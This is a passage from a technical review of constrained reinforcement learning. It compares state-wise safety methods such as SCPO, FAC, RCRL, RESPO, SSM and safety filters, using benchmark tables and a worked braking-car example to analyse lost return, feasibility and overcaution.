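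In an additional test with a simulated humanoid, SCPO had the lowest cost per step but a higher total cost per episode than several baselines. Zhao and colleagues attribute the higher total to more cautious and therefore longer routes.

Setting every limit to zero made the comparison fair, but it also made the state-wise and average constraints equivalent. The experiments therefore compare ways of training for the same constraint, and can't measure how much performance is lost by imposing a state-wise constraint instead of an average one.

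Zhao and colleagues attribute the baselines' higher costs to their reliance on discounted total cost. Discounting may well have hurt training, since with $\gamma = 0.99$ a collision 300 steps ahead counts only 5 per cent as much as an immediate one. The team also corrected an imbalance in SCPO's training data. Once an episode reaches its highest cost, every later increment is zero, so they discarded many of these zeros when training the network that predicts future increments. In the drone task, this raised the return and brought the cost close to zero.

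The TRPO-IPO baseline seems not to have worked. It adds a logarithmic barrier that should keep the cost below its limit, but the barrier is undefined when the limit is zero and the cost is positive. In eight of the 14 tasks, TRPO-IPO's results match those of unconstrained TRPO to four decimal places.

### SCPO in later experiments

SCPO's advantage shrank when Zhao and colleagues ran it again as a baseline for its successor, ASCPO. With the point robot and eight pillars, SCPO's total cost was 3.26, compared with 2.36 for TRPO and 0.84 for CPO. In the first paper, SCPO's cost on this task was 0.26, the lowest of any method. SCPO also had a higher cost than both TRPO and CPO with the swimmer and eight hazards. With the drone and eight hazards, its cost was still lower than CPO's, at 0.07 against 0.10.

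SCPO's construction may contribute to such high totals. After a robot has touched one pillar, further contacts do not raise the maximum, so the constraint does not discourage them for the rest of the episode.

In a task with a single obstacle called a "ghost", neither SCPO nor ASCPO had a measurable cost, but SCPO's return was 1.46, while ASCPO's was 2.40 and most methods' was about 2.4. The constraint therefore did not require SCPO's return to be nearly 1 lower, which suggests that its robot often failed to reach the goal. ASCPO had the higher return in 11 of the 12 pillar, ghost, swimmer and drone tasks, and its total cost was never higher than SCPO's. ASCPO's constraint is stricter than SCPO's, so the constraint cannot account for SCPO's lower returns.

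If $k$ is the weight that ASCPO gives to the variance, the worst cost stays within the limit with probability at least

$$1 - \frac{1}{k^2\psi + 1}$$

where $\psi$ is the smallest variance that any policy produces. If $\psi$ is 0.01, a factor of $k = 10$ guarantees compliance in only half of all episodes, and 95 per cent requires a $k$ of about 44.

### Projection, recovery and optimisation under one protocol

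*Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows lost return more clearly because its tasks have more varied rewards. It reimplements four existing methods on the same base algorithm, TD3, and trains each with five seeds.

- Safety Layer projects each proposed action onto the nearest one that a linear model predicts to be safe.
- Recovery RL hands control to a second, cautious policy when the predicted risk is too high.
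- The Lagrangian method and Feasible Actor-Critic (FAC) build the constraint into the training objective.

Their own method, the Unrolling Safety Layer (USL), first trains a policy with a fixed penalty on predicted cost above a threshold. It then corrects each action in up to 20 small steps that reduce the predicted excess.

The shared constraint caps the expected discounted future cost at 0.1 from every state the agent visits. This is stricter than a cap on the average cost over whole episodes, but it still allows a 10 per cent chance of a violation at the next step. The table gives the return, with the percentage of steps in violation in brackets.

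| Task | TD3, no constraint | Safety Layer | Recovery RL | Lagrangian | FAC | USL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant with speed limit | 1,382 (95%) | 936 (13%) | 966 (15%) | 897 (27%) | 979 (1.1%) | 966 (0.6%) |
| Cart-pole | 238 (13%) | 223 (7.0%) | 204 (0.1%) | 232 (0.03%) | 214 (0.02%) | 228 (0%) |
| Drone on a set path | 249 (48%) | 206 (19%) | 229 (6.2%) | 241 (5.8%) | 218 (6.3%) | 242 (0.2%) |
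| Safety Gym goal | 13.7 (5.4%) | 13.6 (5.2%) | 12.2 (4.1%) | 12.3 (2.5%) | 9.7 (1.8%) | 6.4 (1.5%) |
| Arm pushing a cube | 0.16 (13%) | 0.55 (6.3%) | 0.89 (0.7%) | 0.77 (6.3%) | 0.92 (3.5%) | 0.96 (0.2%) |
| Driving | 0.80 (3.8%) | 0.73 (2.6%) | 0.78 (2.8%) | 0.74 (1.9%) | 0.69 (0.7%) | 0.73 (0.9%) |

On the cart-pole and drone tasks, USL and the Lagrangian method kept 96 to 97 per cent of the unconstrained return. Recovery RL lost 14 per cent on the cart-pole task, and Safety Layer lost 17 per cent on the drone task while violating the constraint in 19 per cent of steps. USL had better return and safety in each case, so these losses were not an unavoidable result of the constraint.

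On the speed-limit task, every method lost around 30 per cent in performance. FAC and USL, which were trained differently, ended within 1.4 per cent of each other and violated the constraint in about 1 per cent of steps. Much of the performance loss probably comes from slowing down.

On the Safety Gym task, USL earned less than half of the unconstrained return and a third less than FAC, although the paper's summary describes its returns as higher or competitive. It reduced violations from 1.8 to 1.5 per cent of steps. Safety Layer kept nearly all of the unconstrained return because it prevented almost no violations. No method eliminated violations, so the highest return possible without them on this task remains unknown.

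On the pushing task, every constrained agent outperformed TD3, the unconstrained agent. TD3 must therefore have trained badly there, so its return is not the upper bound the paper takes it to be.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the two parts of USL separately. With the drone, correcting the actions of a policy trained without the penalty gave a return of 212, compared with 242 for the full method. The nearest action that looks safe is often not the best safe action. A policy trained with the penalty already accounts for the constraint, so it needs less correction, and adding the correction barely changed its return.

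USL's good results did not carry over to the SCPO experiments. Zhao and colleagues used the same number and size of correction steps but built USL on TRPO and trained without the constraint for the first third of the run. With the point robot and eight hazards, USL's total cost was 0.59, slightly above unconstrained TRPO's 0.54.

### Peak costs when the simulator is wrong

A policy that stays within a cost limit in simulation may exceed it on a real robot. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues therefore require the peak-cost limit to hold for every model within a set distance of the simulator. This requirement can rule out policies but cannot add any, so the best return in the original simulator stays the same or falls.

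Their algorithm, RP-CRL, estimates the peak cost from each state with

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,c(s) + \gamma \max\big\{c(s),\; \mathbb{E}[V(s')]\big\}$$

and makes the estimate more pessimistic to allow for errors in the model. The formula averages over next states before it takes the maximum, so it can understate the expected worst cost. If the present cost is 0.5 and the next and last cost is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the expected worst cost is 0.75, but the formula gives 0.5 when $\gamma = 1$.

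RP-CRL uses a fixed constant $\beta$ instead of a multiplier to decide whether each update should improve the return or reduce the peak cost. The paper proves that the ideal solution achieves at least as high a return in the worst case as the best policy that meets the limit, but may exceed the limit by up to $1/((1-\gamma)\beta)$. In the balancing task CartPole, $\beta$ was 25 and the limit was 2, so the solution could exceed the limit by up to 4 if $\gamma$ was 0.99.

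The team trained RP-CRL with random changes in gravity and compared it with agents trained under normal gravity. On the running robot HalfCheetah, RP-CRL had a lower return during training than two of these agents, including one with the same objective. When the team tested all the agents under changed gravity, RP-CRL had the highest return and kept its peak cost below the limit of 0.1. It also performed best on CartPole under changed gravity, with a peak cost of zero. A Lagrangian agent with a limit on total cost exceeded the peak limit there.

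RP-CRL was also learning in a more difficult environment, so its lower return in training cannot be attributed to robustness alone. The HalfCheetah test was also a weak test of the constraint. Its cost depends only on the torque the robot applies, so a policy that always keeps torque low is safe under any gravity.

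## Start states from which no policy is safe

A car moving at 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by at most 5 metres per second squared, needs $20^2/(2 \times 5) = 40$ metres to stop. Suppose that the car cannot steer and that each episode begins with an obstacle straight ahead, at any distance from 0 to 100 metres with equal probability. In 40 per cent of episodes the obstacle is closer than 40 metres, and the car will hit it whatever it does. No policy can therefore satisfy a constraint that requires safety from every start. The required loss is also undefined, because there is no best safe return to compare with.

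An average limit has the same problem. If each collision has a cost of 1, the average cost is at least 0.4, so no policy can meet a limit of 0.1. A limit of exactly 0.4 would work, because the unavoidable collisions would account for all of it and the car would have to avoid all the others. But the designer would need to know that figure in advance. A limit of 0.5 lets the car crash in one in six of the episodes it could have completed safely.

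### How one multiplier makes the car overcautious

A Lagrangian method with a limit of 0.1 raises its multiplier $\lambda$ in proportion to the average cost minus 0.1. This difference is always at least 0.3, so the multiplier grows without bound.

If the brakes were perfect and the algorithm's estimates exact, this would not affect the car's behaviour from distant starts, because a policy with no collisions pays no penalty at any $\lambda$. Real brakes are less precise. Suppose that a car aiming to stop $m$ metres short of the obstacle hits it with probability $e^{-m}$, and that each metre of margin lowers the return by 1 because the car has to brake harder. From a start 60 metres away, the car then maximises

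$$-m - \lambda e^{-m}$$

and the best margin is $m = \ln\lambda$. A multiplier of 10 gives a margin of 2.3 metres and a collision probability of 0.1, exactly the limit. At 1,000 the margin is 6.9 metres, and at a million it is 13.8. In the end the car brakes as hard as it can from the first moment and stops 20 metres short. The collisions that drive the multiplier up all begin less than about 42 metres from the obstacle, and no amount of caution at 60 metres prevents any of them.

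*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* describes how a uniform penalty generally makes the policy too cautious in safe regions and leaves it unsafe in hazardous ones.

Removing the infeasible starts does not fully solve the problem. Ma and colleagues trained a policy to brake a car under an average limit, with the same maximum deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, and drew every training start from the feasible region. They then ran the policy from a grid of 10,000 combinations of distance and speed. The set of starts from which it avoided a collision matched the true feasible region poorly.

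### A multiplier for each state

Ma and colleagues' algorithm, Feasible Actor-Critic (FAC), applies its limit $d$ separately to each feasible start and gives every state its own multiplier $\lambda(s)$. With $V^\pi(s)$ for the expected return from state $s$ and $V_c^\pi(s)$ for the expected discounted cost, it looks for a policy and multipliers that solve

$$\min_\pi \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[-V^\pi(s) + \lambda(s)\big(V_c^\pi(s) - d\big)\Big]$$

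The algorithm averages over all start states, so it doesn't have to identify the feasible ones in advance. A neural network represents the multipliers, because a continuous state space would need infinitely many.

If the best policy from state $s$ keeps the cost strictly below $d$, the multiplier $\lambda(s)$ falls to zero. If the limit restricts the policy, $\lambda(s)$ settles at a positive value. If every policy exceeds the limit, $V_c^\pi(s) - d$ is always positive, so $\lambda(s)$ goes to infinity. In the braking example, the multiplier for a start at 20 metres can therefore grow forever while the one for 60 metres stays at 10.

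The multipliers also indicate which states are in the feasible set. For two Safety Gym tasks, Ma and colleagues treated any value above 2 as infinite, a threshold they based on the relative sizes of the reward and cost gradients. In one episode, the value rose above 2 when moving blocks stood in the robot's way, and the robot turned and waited. Once a block moved aside, the value dropped below 2 and the robot drove around the remaining obstacles. The value reached zero near the goal.

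In these two tasks the limit allowed hazardous contact in up to 10 per cent of steps, which corresponds to a discounted cost of $0.1/(1-0.99) = 10$. The team counted a test episode as dangerous if hazardous contact occurred in more than 10 per cent of its steps.

| Method | Point Button: return | Hazardous steps | Dangerous episodes in 100 | Car Goal: return | Hazardous steps | Dangerous episodes in 100 |
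|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAC | 17.1 | 6.4% | 3 | 7.5 | 6.1% | 8 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 18.8 | 10.5% | 52 | 12.5 | 12.3% | 69 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 20.5 | 11.1% | 66 | 11.0 | 9.8% | 47 |
| CPO | 25.7 | 13.2% | 73 | 18.6 | 16.7% | 77 |

PPO-Lagrangian on Car Goal gives the fairest comparison because it is the only baseline that met the average limit. FAC's return was 32 per cent lower, and it had 8 dangerous episodes instead of 47. FAC's hazardous steps made up 6.1 per cent of the total, against a limit of 10 per cent, so it may have been more careful than required, in which case some of the lost return was avoidable. However, a policy that meets the limit from every start will also average below 10 per cent if some starts are easy, so the gap alone does not prove that FAC was too cautious.

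The abstract's claim that FAC earns higher average rewards than previous methods is true only of the paper's other three tasks, in which robots walk under a speed limit of 1.5. FAC earned 1,318 to CPO's 1,303 on HalfCheetah, 1,651 to 979 on Walker2d, and 2,121 to 1,898 on Ant. CPO also kept its average speed below the limit on all three. FAC's constraint is stricter than CPO's, so its lead comes from better training.

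### Reward inside the feasible set, damage control outside it

FAC still limits an expected total. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, require that no violation ever occurs from a feasible start, and they say what the agent should do from the others. Let $h(s)$ be positive in a violation, $V_h^\pi(s)$ the worst value of $h$ that policy $\pi$ will meet from $s$ onwards, and $S_f$ the largest feasible set. Their method, RCRL, solves

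$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_s\Big[V^\pi(s)\,\mathbf{1}\{s \in S_f\} - V_h^\pi(s)\,\mathbf{1}\{s \notin S_f\}\Big] \quad \text{subject to } V_h^\pi(s) \le 0 \text{ for every start } s \in S_f$$

From 60 metres, the car maximises reward while avoiding a collision. From 20 metres, it minimises the worst violation regardless of reward. If $h$ measures impact speed, full braking lowers it from 20 to $\sqrt{20^2 - 2\times5\times20} \approx 14.1$ metres per second.

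RCRL is designed to ignore reward from some start states, as it does in 40 per cent of the car's episodes. A benchmark that averages return over all starts therefore penalises RCRL for working as designed.

To find the feasible set, RCRL learns the worst future violation from a simple relation. The worst violation from now on is either the present one or the worst from the next state $s'$ on:

$$V_h^\pi(s) = \max\{h(s),\, V_h^\pi(s')\}$$

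The training target is $(1-\gamma)h(s) + \gamma\max\{h(s), V_h^\pi(s')\}$, because the discount guarantees that repeated updates converge. The discount also makes the estimate too low. For example, if $\gamma = 0.99$, the current state has $h = -1$, and all later states have $h = 0.005$, the target is $-0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.005 \approx -0.005$, so the algorithm classifies a state as safe one step before a small violation. The error is always in this direction, so it enlarges the estimated feasible set and causes violations instead of lost return. It disappears as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

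RCRL also uses a network of multipliers, but caps them at a large value $\lambda_{\max}$. In infeasible states the multiplier rises to the cap, where the violation outweighs the reward. Yu and colleagues show that the solution approaches that of the original problem as the cap grows. They also show that if the start states cover the whole feasible set, any policy that meets the constraint is safe from every state in that set, so the ideal version of RCRL has no safe-set loss. Their convergence theorem guarantees only a locally optimal policy, so training loss is still possible.

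In a first experiment, RCRL's learned set closely matched a numerical solution for the true set. An object moves along a line with a maximum acceleration of 0.5, and its position and velocity must both stay between −5 and 5. By direct calculation, only 42 per cent of the states within these limits are feasible, because a fast object near the edge cannot stop in time.

### Hand-designed energy functions

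Control engineers often avoid computing the feasible set by writing down a condition that implies safety. A control barrier function is one such condition. In the form that Yu and colleagues tested, the state must satisfy

$$\dot h(s) + \mu h(s) \le 0$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$ and the designer chooses $\mu$ between 0 and 1. For the braking car, let $h$ be minus the distance $D$ to the obstacle. The condition then says that the speed may not exceed $\mu D$, so the car must slow down in proportion to the remaining distance.

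To follow this rule at its boundary, the car has to brake at $\mu$ times its speed. The car can brake at no more than 5 metres per second squared, so at 20 metres per second it can do this from every start the rule accepts only if $\mu$ is at most 0.25. With $\mu = 0.25$, the rule requires a distance of 80 metres at that speed, twice what the car needs. At 4 metres per second, it requires 16 metres when 1.6 would be enough. The rule therefore accepts only 20 per cent of the starts, although 60 per cent are feasible.

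Yu and colleagues found the same kind of loss on a simulated quadrotor that had to follow a circle while keeping its altitude between 0.5 and 1.5. Part of the circle lay outside this band, so any safe policy had to lose some return. Every method used SAC as its base algorithm. RCRL's policy finished training without violations and followed the circle closely inside the band. The barrier-function policy also avoided violations, but it only flew horizontally. Its learned safe set excluded every state with a vertical speed of 1, up or down, even in the middle of the band. Both policies met the constraint, so the difference between their returns is overconservatism, and the shape of the learned set suggests that safe-set loss is the main cause.

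A second energy function, called a safety index, erred in the opposite direction and made the quadrotor fly above the band before settling into horizontal flight within it. The Lagrangian and fixed-penalty agents earned higher returns than RCRL but violated the safety constraint.

On Safety Gym, RCRL had the lowest violation rates, and its returns were similar to or higher than those of the two energy-function methods. But early in training it had more violations than they did, because it explores up to the boundary of the feasible set.

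### A probability in place of yes or no

RCRL assumes that an action always has the same result in the same state. Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, drop this assumption. Their method, RESPO, replaces the question of whether a state is feasible with the probability $\phi^\pi(s)$ that policy $\pi$ will ever cause a violation from there. This probability is 1 in a violation and otherwise equals the average of $\phi^\pi$ over the possible next states. With $\phi^*$ for its value under a safest policy, RESPO maximises

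$$\mathbb{E}_s\Big[V^\pi(s)\big(1-\phi^*(s)\big) - V_c^\pi(s)\,\phi^*(s)\Big]$$

and requires $V_c^\pi(s) = 0$ with probability $1-\phi^*(s)$. A state with a 10 per cent risk of violation under the safest policy keeps nine tenths of its weight on reward.

In practice, a network learns an estimate $p(s)$ of $\phi^*(s)$, and the policy minimises

$$\big[-V^\pi(s) + \lambda V_c^\pi(s)\big]\big(1-p(s)\big) + V_c^\pi(s)\,p(s)$$

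Each update raises the multiplier $\lambda$ in proportion to $V_c^\pi(s)(1-p(s))$. A start state with $p(s) = 1$ therefore does not affect $\lambda$, which removes the main cause of the braking car's excessive caution.

RESPO only partly solves this problem, because it discounts its estimate to make learning stable. If the car starts 20 metres away, it hits the obstacle after about 1.2 seconds of full braking. With steps of 0.1 seconds and a discount factor of 0.99, $p$ is about 0.89, so the start still raises the multiplier with 11 per cent of its original weight. As with any cost limit of zero, the multiplier never falls, so it can keep rising until it reaches the bound the algorithm imposes.

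RESPO also changes what happens outside the feasible set, where it minimises total discounted cost instead of the worst violation. For example, a robot in a hazardous area might have to choose between staying, at a cost of 1 per step forever, and leaving, at a single immediate cost of 10. Under RCRL the robot stays, because its worst violation is then 1 instead of 10. Under RESPO it leaves if $\gamma$ is above 0.9, because the total discounted cost of staying, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is then more than 10. Ganai and colleagues prove more generally that, in problems without randomness, RESPO's best policy returns to the feasible set if the agent can get back there and $\gamma$ is close enough to 1.

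The total also gives a clearer training signal. If a policy learns to avoid nine of ten equally bad violations, the total falls by about nine tenths, while the worst violation stays the same.

Ganai and colleagues compared RESPO with RCRL, FAC, a barrier function and several average-cost methods on tasks from Safety Gym and two other collections, with FAC's limit set to zero. FAC and the barrier function usually had low costs and low returns. On Point Button, RCRL's return was slightly higher than RESPO's, but its cost was more than three times as high. On HalfCheetah, RESPO had the highest return of the constrained methods and no violations. When they replaced RESPO's objective with an average-cost constraint at a limit of zero, PPO-Lagrangian's returns fell close to zero. With non-negative costs, a zero average already means safety from every start, so the constraint cannot be the reason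 for the low returns.

RESPO needs $p$ to change more slowly than the policy but faster than the multiplier. Raising the learning rate of $p$ made it track the current policy's violation probability instead of the safest policy's, so it classified too many states as dangerous. Lowering the rate meant that the multiplier could become very large before $p$ was accurate. Both changes led to overcautious policies with low returns.

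### Random disturbances with no upper bound

A yes-or-no definition of feasibility can classify every start as infeasible when random errors have no maximum size. Suppose the car is set to stop 10 metres short, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1 metre. The probability of a collision is less than one in $10^{23}$, but it isn't zero. The same is true from every start, however distant, so no start is feasible. RCRL would then ignore reward everywhere. Ganai and colleagues call the yes-or-no definition too conservative and impractical for this reason.

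If every step of a task that never ends carries a one-in-a-million risk of violation, a violation will eventually occur with probability one, so $\phi^*$ equals 1 in every state and does not help on its own. With RESPO's discounting at $\gamma = 0.99$, the estimate $p$ is only about one in ten thousand, so reward keeps nearly all its weight.

One remedy is to assume a bound on the disturbance and require safety against everything within it. If a wet road can reduce the car's deceleration by up to 1 metre per second squared, the car needs 50 metres to stop in the worst case, and 50 per cent of starts are infeasible instead of 40 per cent. A start at 45 metres then counts as infeasible, although the car could usually stop in time. If the bound is 2, the car needs 67 metres. Li and colleagues describe an algorithm called DRAC that treats this problem as a game between the agent and an opponent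 who chooses the worst permitted disturbance. The agent's feasible set contains the states from which it can stay safe against any permitted disturbance.

The designer can instead accept a small probability $\delta$ of violation from each start. FAC's limit bounds this probability if a collision has a cost of 1, ends the episode and is not discounted. With the imprecise brakes from before, a margin of $m$ metres leaves a collision probability of $e^{-m}$, so a start is feasible if its distance is at least $40 + \ln(1/\delta)$ metres.

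| Accepted collision probability | Smallest feasible distance | Share of starts that are feasible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 42.3 m | 58% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 46.9 m | 53% |
| 1 in a million | 53.8 m | 46% |
| 0 | none | 0% |

Most of the feasible set here remains even when the accepted probability is very small, and it disappears only when that probability is exactly zero. This result depends on how quickly the risk falls with distance. If the risk stays at one in a thousand whatever the agent does, every state is infeasible at a limit of one in a million.

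### Feasibility from recorded data

All the methods so far learn by acting, so they cause violations during training. FISOR, which Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead learns from a fixed set of recorded data. As Li and colleagues describe it, FISOR pursues reward in feasible states and safety in infeasible ones, as RCRL does. It then imitates the recorded actions, giving more weight to those that serve whichever aim applies.

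Deciding whether a state is feasible is harder with only recorded data. A state is feasible if its safest action avoids every future violation, so an algorithm needs the minimum over actions of $Q_h(s,a)$, the worst future violation after action $a$. But a neural network's estimates are unreliable for actions that are not in the data. FISOR therefore fits a value $V$ to the recorded actions only, using an asymmetric squared error. With $\tau = 0.1$, actions with $Q_h$ below $V$ get a weight of 0.9 and those above it get 0.1, which moves $V$ towards the $Q_h$ values of the safest recorded actions.

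Suppose that half of the recorded actions in a state are safe, with $Q_h = -1$, and half lead to a violation, with $Q_h = 1$. The fitted value is then −0.8, close to the true minimum of −1. If only one action in ten is safe, the value is 0, the boundary of the feasible set. If safe actions are any rarer, the algorithm classifies the state as infeasible and forgoes reward there, even though a safe action exists. The size of this safe-set loss depends on how often the people or programs that produced the data acted safely.

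Li and colleagues tried the same estimate in online training, on a quadrotor that has to settle at a target. Its average final distance from the target, summed over position, speed and angles, was 3.6, and 0.4 per cent of 500 test episodes contained a violation. When they estimated the minimum by comparing 32 candidate actions at each state, the distance was 0.45 and there were no violations, so the constraint did not require the larger distance. With 8 candidates, the distance was 0.32, but 2.2 per cent of episodes contained a violation.

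### Steadier multiplier networks

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that FAC's training oscillates. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network* traces this to two problems. Every multiplier responds late, because it rises only after violations occur and falls only after they stop. A network also spreads each mistake to similar states, so raising the multiplier at the edge of a hazard raises it in the safe area next to it. In the braking example, the ever-growing multiplier for a start at 39 metres could make the car too cautious at 45 metres.

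The paper's method, ALaM, changes both the policy's penalty and the way the network learns. Let $F(s)$ be the expected discounted cost from state $s$, where a violation costs 1 per step. Where the constraint is violated, the policy pays

$$\lambda(s)F(s) + \frac{\rho}{2}F(s)^2$$

The squared term makes the penalty react at once. Its slope is $\lambda(s) + \rho F(s)$, so with $\lambda = 2$, $\rho = 5$ and $F = 0.4$, the policy already behaves as if the multiplier were 4. The algorithm then trains the network to output that number:

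$$\lambda_{\text{target}}(s) = \max\{\lambda(s) + \rho F(s),\, 0\}$$

FAC instead changes the network's parameters in the direction that raises the penalty on current violations, and the resulting change in $\lambda(s)$ can be much larger or smaller than intended.

The experiments covered eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five seeds each and allowed a discounted cost of 0.1. ALaM had the best combination of return and cost overall. On the Button tasks, the other methods either violated the constraint heavily or had low returns. A version of ALaM that updated its network the way FAC does oscillated more and had worse returns and costs, which confirms that much of the difference comes from training.

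Maps of the learned multipliers help explain the low returns. At high speed, a FAC-style network gave nearly the whole arena a high penalty, which gave the robot a reason to avoid moving fast anywhere. ALaM's network gave high penalties to the hazards and to a surrounding zone that widened with speed, as braking distance does.

ALaM does not handle infeasible starts, however. Its formulation requires safety from every start, and its convergence proof assumes that this is possible. From a start where $F(s)$ always exceeds the tolerance, the target rises at every update, with no upper limit. RCRL's cap or RESPO's weighting would still be needed.

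### Safe actions in separate groups

Even when the feasible set is accurate, the policy may be unable to use it well. Most algorithms use a Gaussian policy, which chooses a mean action and adds random noise. Its distribution has a single peak, so when the safe actions form separate groups, such as steering left or right of an obstacle, the policy tends to settle on the group it found early.

In a deterministic environment, some deterministic policy is optimal, so a Gaussian policy with very little noise need not lose return for lack of variety in its actions. The loss comes mostly from getting stuck during training. The one exception is when the best route is on the left from some positions and on the right from others. A mean action that varies smoothly with position then has to pass through the dangerous middle somewhere, so the policy must either run that risk or always use the same side.

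Li and colleagues' method, Safe Score Matching (SSM), uses a diffusion policy instead. This kind of policy starts from random noise and turns it into an action in several small steps, five in their experiments, and it can represent any number of separate groups. With $Q_r$ for the expected return after an action, SSM aims for the action distribution

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \propto \begin{cases} e^{\alpha Q_r(s,a)}\,\mathbf{1}\{Q_h(s,a) \le 0\} & \text{if } s \text{ is feasible} \\ e^{-\beta Q_h(s,a)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

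where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive constants. In feasible states, only actions that avoid all future violations have any probability, and those with higher returns are more likely. In other states, the policy favours actions that keep the worst violation small. The method has no Lagrange multiplier, so infeasible starts cannot drive one up.

On two Safety-Gymnasium speed tasks, the team compared SSM with two average-cost methods, CAL and ALGD, and with two reachability methods, RESPO and an off-policy version of RCRL called RAC. ALGD also uses a diffusion policy. The average-cost methods had a limit of 25. RESPO trained for ten million steps and the others for one million.

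| Method | Constraint | HalfCheetah return | HalfCheetah cost | Swimmer return | Swimmer cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSM | every state | 2,754 | 0.0 | 45 | 0.5 |
| RESPO | every state | 2,323 | 8.4 | 37 | 8.4 |
| RAC | every state | 5,014 | 391.7 | 75 | 14.5 |
| CAL | average | 2,631 | 28.3 | 31 | 27.9 |
| ALGD | average | 2,695 | 42.0 | 49 | 6.5 |

On HalfCheetah, SSM almost never broke the speed limit and still earned slightly more than both average-cost agents, which broke it more often than their own cost limit allowed. Those two agents must therefore have trained less well. SSM probably lost some return too, because the best published result that Milosevic and colleagues list is about a fifth higher, although differences in training length or simulator version may explain part of the gap.

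RAC's return on HalfCheetah is high because, in two of its five runs, the multiplier fell to about zero and the robot broke the limit at almost every step. On Swimmer, ALGD's return was 9 per cent higher than SSM's, at an average cost of 6.5. Both returns varied by about 5 between seeds, so this difference could be due to chance.

The team also had each method classify starts as safe or unsafe for three flying tasks, then checked the classifications with test flights. CAL classified the largest number of unsafe starts as safe in every task. On two tasks, SSM's safe classifications were correct more often than any other method's. On the third, where the reference path repeatedly approaches the altitude limits, SSM classified the fewest starts as safe and was less accurate than RESPO, though it still followed the path best.

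These comparisons change the constraint, the policy type and the training method at once. A further test on the navigation task CarGoal1, with a fixed layout of hazards, separates their effects better. In this test, Li and colleagues trained a Gaussian policy and a diffusion policy with the same kind of Lagrangian penalty on average cost.

| Policy | Cost limit | Return | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
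| Gaussian | 5 | 30.9 | 8.3 |
| Diffusion | 5 | 36.3 | 1.6 |
| Gaussian | 0 | 29.0 | 5.7 |
| Diffusion | 0 | 36.3 | 1.3 |
| SSM (diffusion) | none; every state | 36.1 | 1.0 |

At a cost limit of zero, the diffusion policy's return was 25 per cent higher than the Gaussian policy's, with less than a quarter of the cost. This supports the idea that some apparent conservatism comes from the type of policy, although the two base algorithms also differ in how they train. Lowering the limit from 5 to 0 did not reduce the diffusion policy's return.

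SSM's constraint added little here. It is equivalent to an average limit of zero, and the two diffusion agents had nearly the same results. SSM completed 93.5 per cent of its episodes without a violation, so neither agent fully met the constraint. Li and colleagues name the learned estimate of $Q_h$ as their method's main weakness. If the estimate's error never exceeded a known amount $\varepsilon$, accepting only actions with an estimated $Q_h \le -\varepsilon$ would exclude every unsafe action, but also some safe ones near the boundary. No such bound is known for the trained networks, and the experiments used a margin of zero.

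## Safety filters and the claim that they cost no return

Methods such as RCRL and SSM estimate the feasible set to change what the agent learns. A safety filter uses the set outside the agent. It checks each action the policy proposes and replaces any that would take the system out of the safe region. The policy can then be trained only to maximise reward.

In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen, Hu and Fisac prove that a good enough filter does not reduce return in the long run, compared with the best policy that never fails. Many researchers expect a filter to reduce performance because it overrides the policy and limits exploration.

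### What a perfect filter does

The braking car from the previous section needs 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. At 60 metres from the obstacle, a good filter does not interfere. At 40 metres, it applies the brakes fully, whatever action the policy outputs.

In general, an action is safe in state $s$ if every state that could follow it is feasible. Let $\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)$ be the set of these actions, and let $\phi(s,a)$ be the action that the filter carries out when the policy proposes $a$. Oh and colleagues call a filter perfect if, in every feasible state,

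$$\phi(s,a) \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s) \;\text{ for every } a, \qquad \phi(s,a) = a \;\text{ for every } a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)$$

The filter must always carry out a safe action and must never change an action that is already safe. When the policy proposes an unsafe action, the filter may replace it with any safe one.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists, every episode starts in the feasible set, rewards are bounded, and the reward function and transition probabilities do not change over time. Under these conditions, training never causes a failure. If a policy's return in the filtered environment is within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum, running it with the same filter achieves a return within $\varepsilon$ of that of the best policy that never fails.

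The proof has four steps.

1. The episode starts in a feasible state, and the filter allows only actions whose every outcome is feasible. The agent therefore never leaves the feasible set, however bad its policy is.
2. The filter can count as part of the environment. The agent proposes $a$, the environment carries out $\phi(s,a)$, and the agent receives the resulting reward and next state. This is an ordinary decision problem with bounded rewards, so an algorithm that converges on such problems also converges here, provided that it still explores enough.
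3. For any estimate $V$ of future return, the best proposal in the filtered environment is worth exactly as much as the best safe action in the original one:

$$\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \Big\{ r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(s') \mid s, \phi(s,a)\big] \Big\} = \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)} \Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(s') \mid s, a\big] \Big\}$$

The two sides are equal because the filter can produce every safe action and nothing else. Since $\gamma$ is below 1, repeating this calculation leads to a single solution. The best return in the filtered environment therefore equals the best return of any policy that never fails. A trained policy earns its return through the actions that the filter carries out, so its shortfall $\varepsilon$ is the same in both problems.

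A perfect filter causes no safe-set loss. It also leaves no training loss in the long run if the algorithm finds the best policy, but algorithms with neural networks often don't. The theorem does not cover the speed of learning.

The theorem does not address required loss. In the rare-hazard problem, a perfect filter always blocks the risky action. The agent then earns 1, the best return without failures, so the theorem holds exactly. An average limit of 0.01, however, would have allowed a return of 10. Oh and colleagues conclude that their result corrects a misconception that enforcing safety inevitably limits performance. They are right about the filter as a way of enforcing the constraint, but the constraint itself can still greatly reduce the return.

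### Two tasks for a car that can always stop

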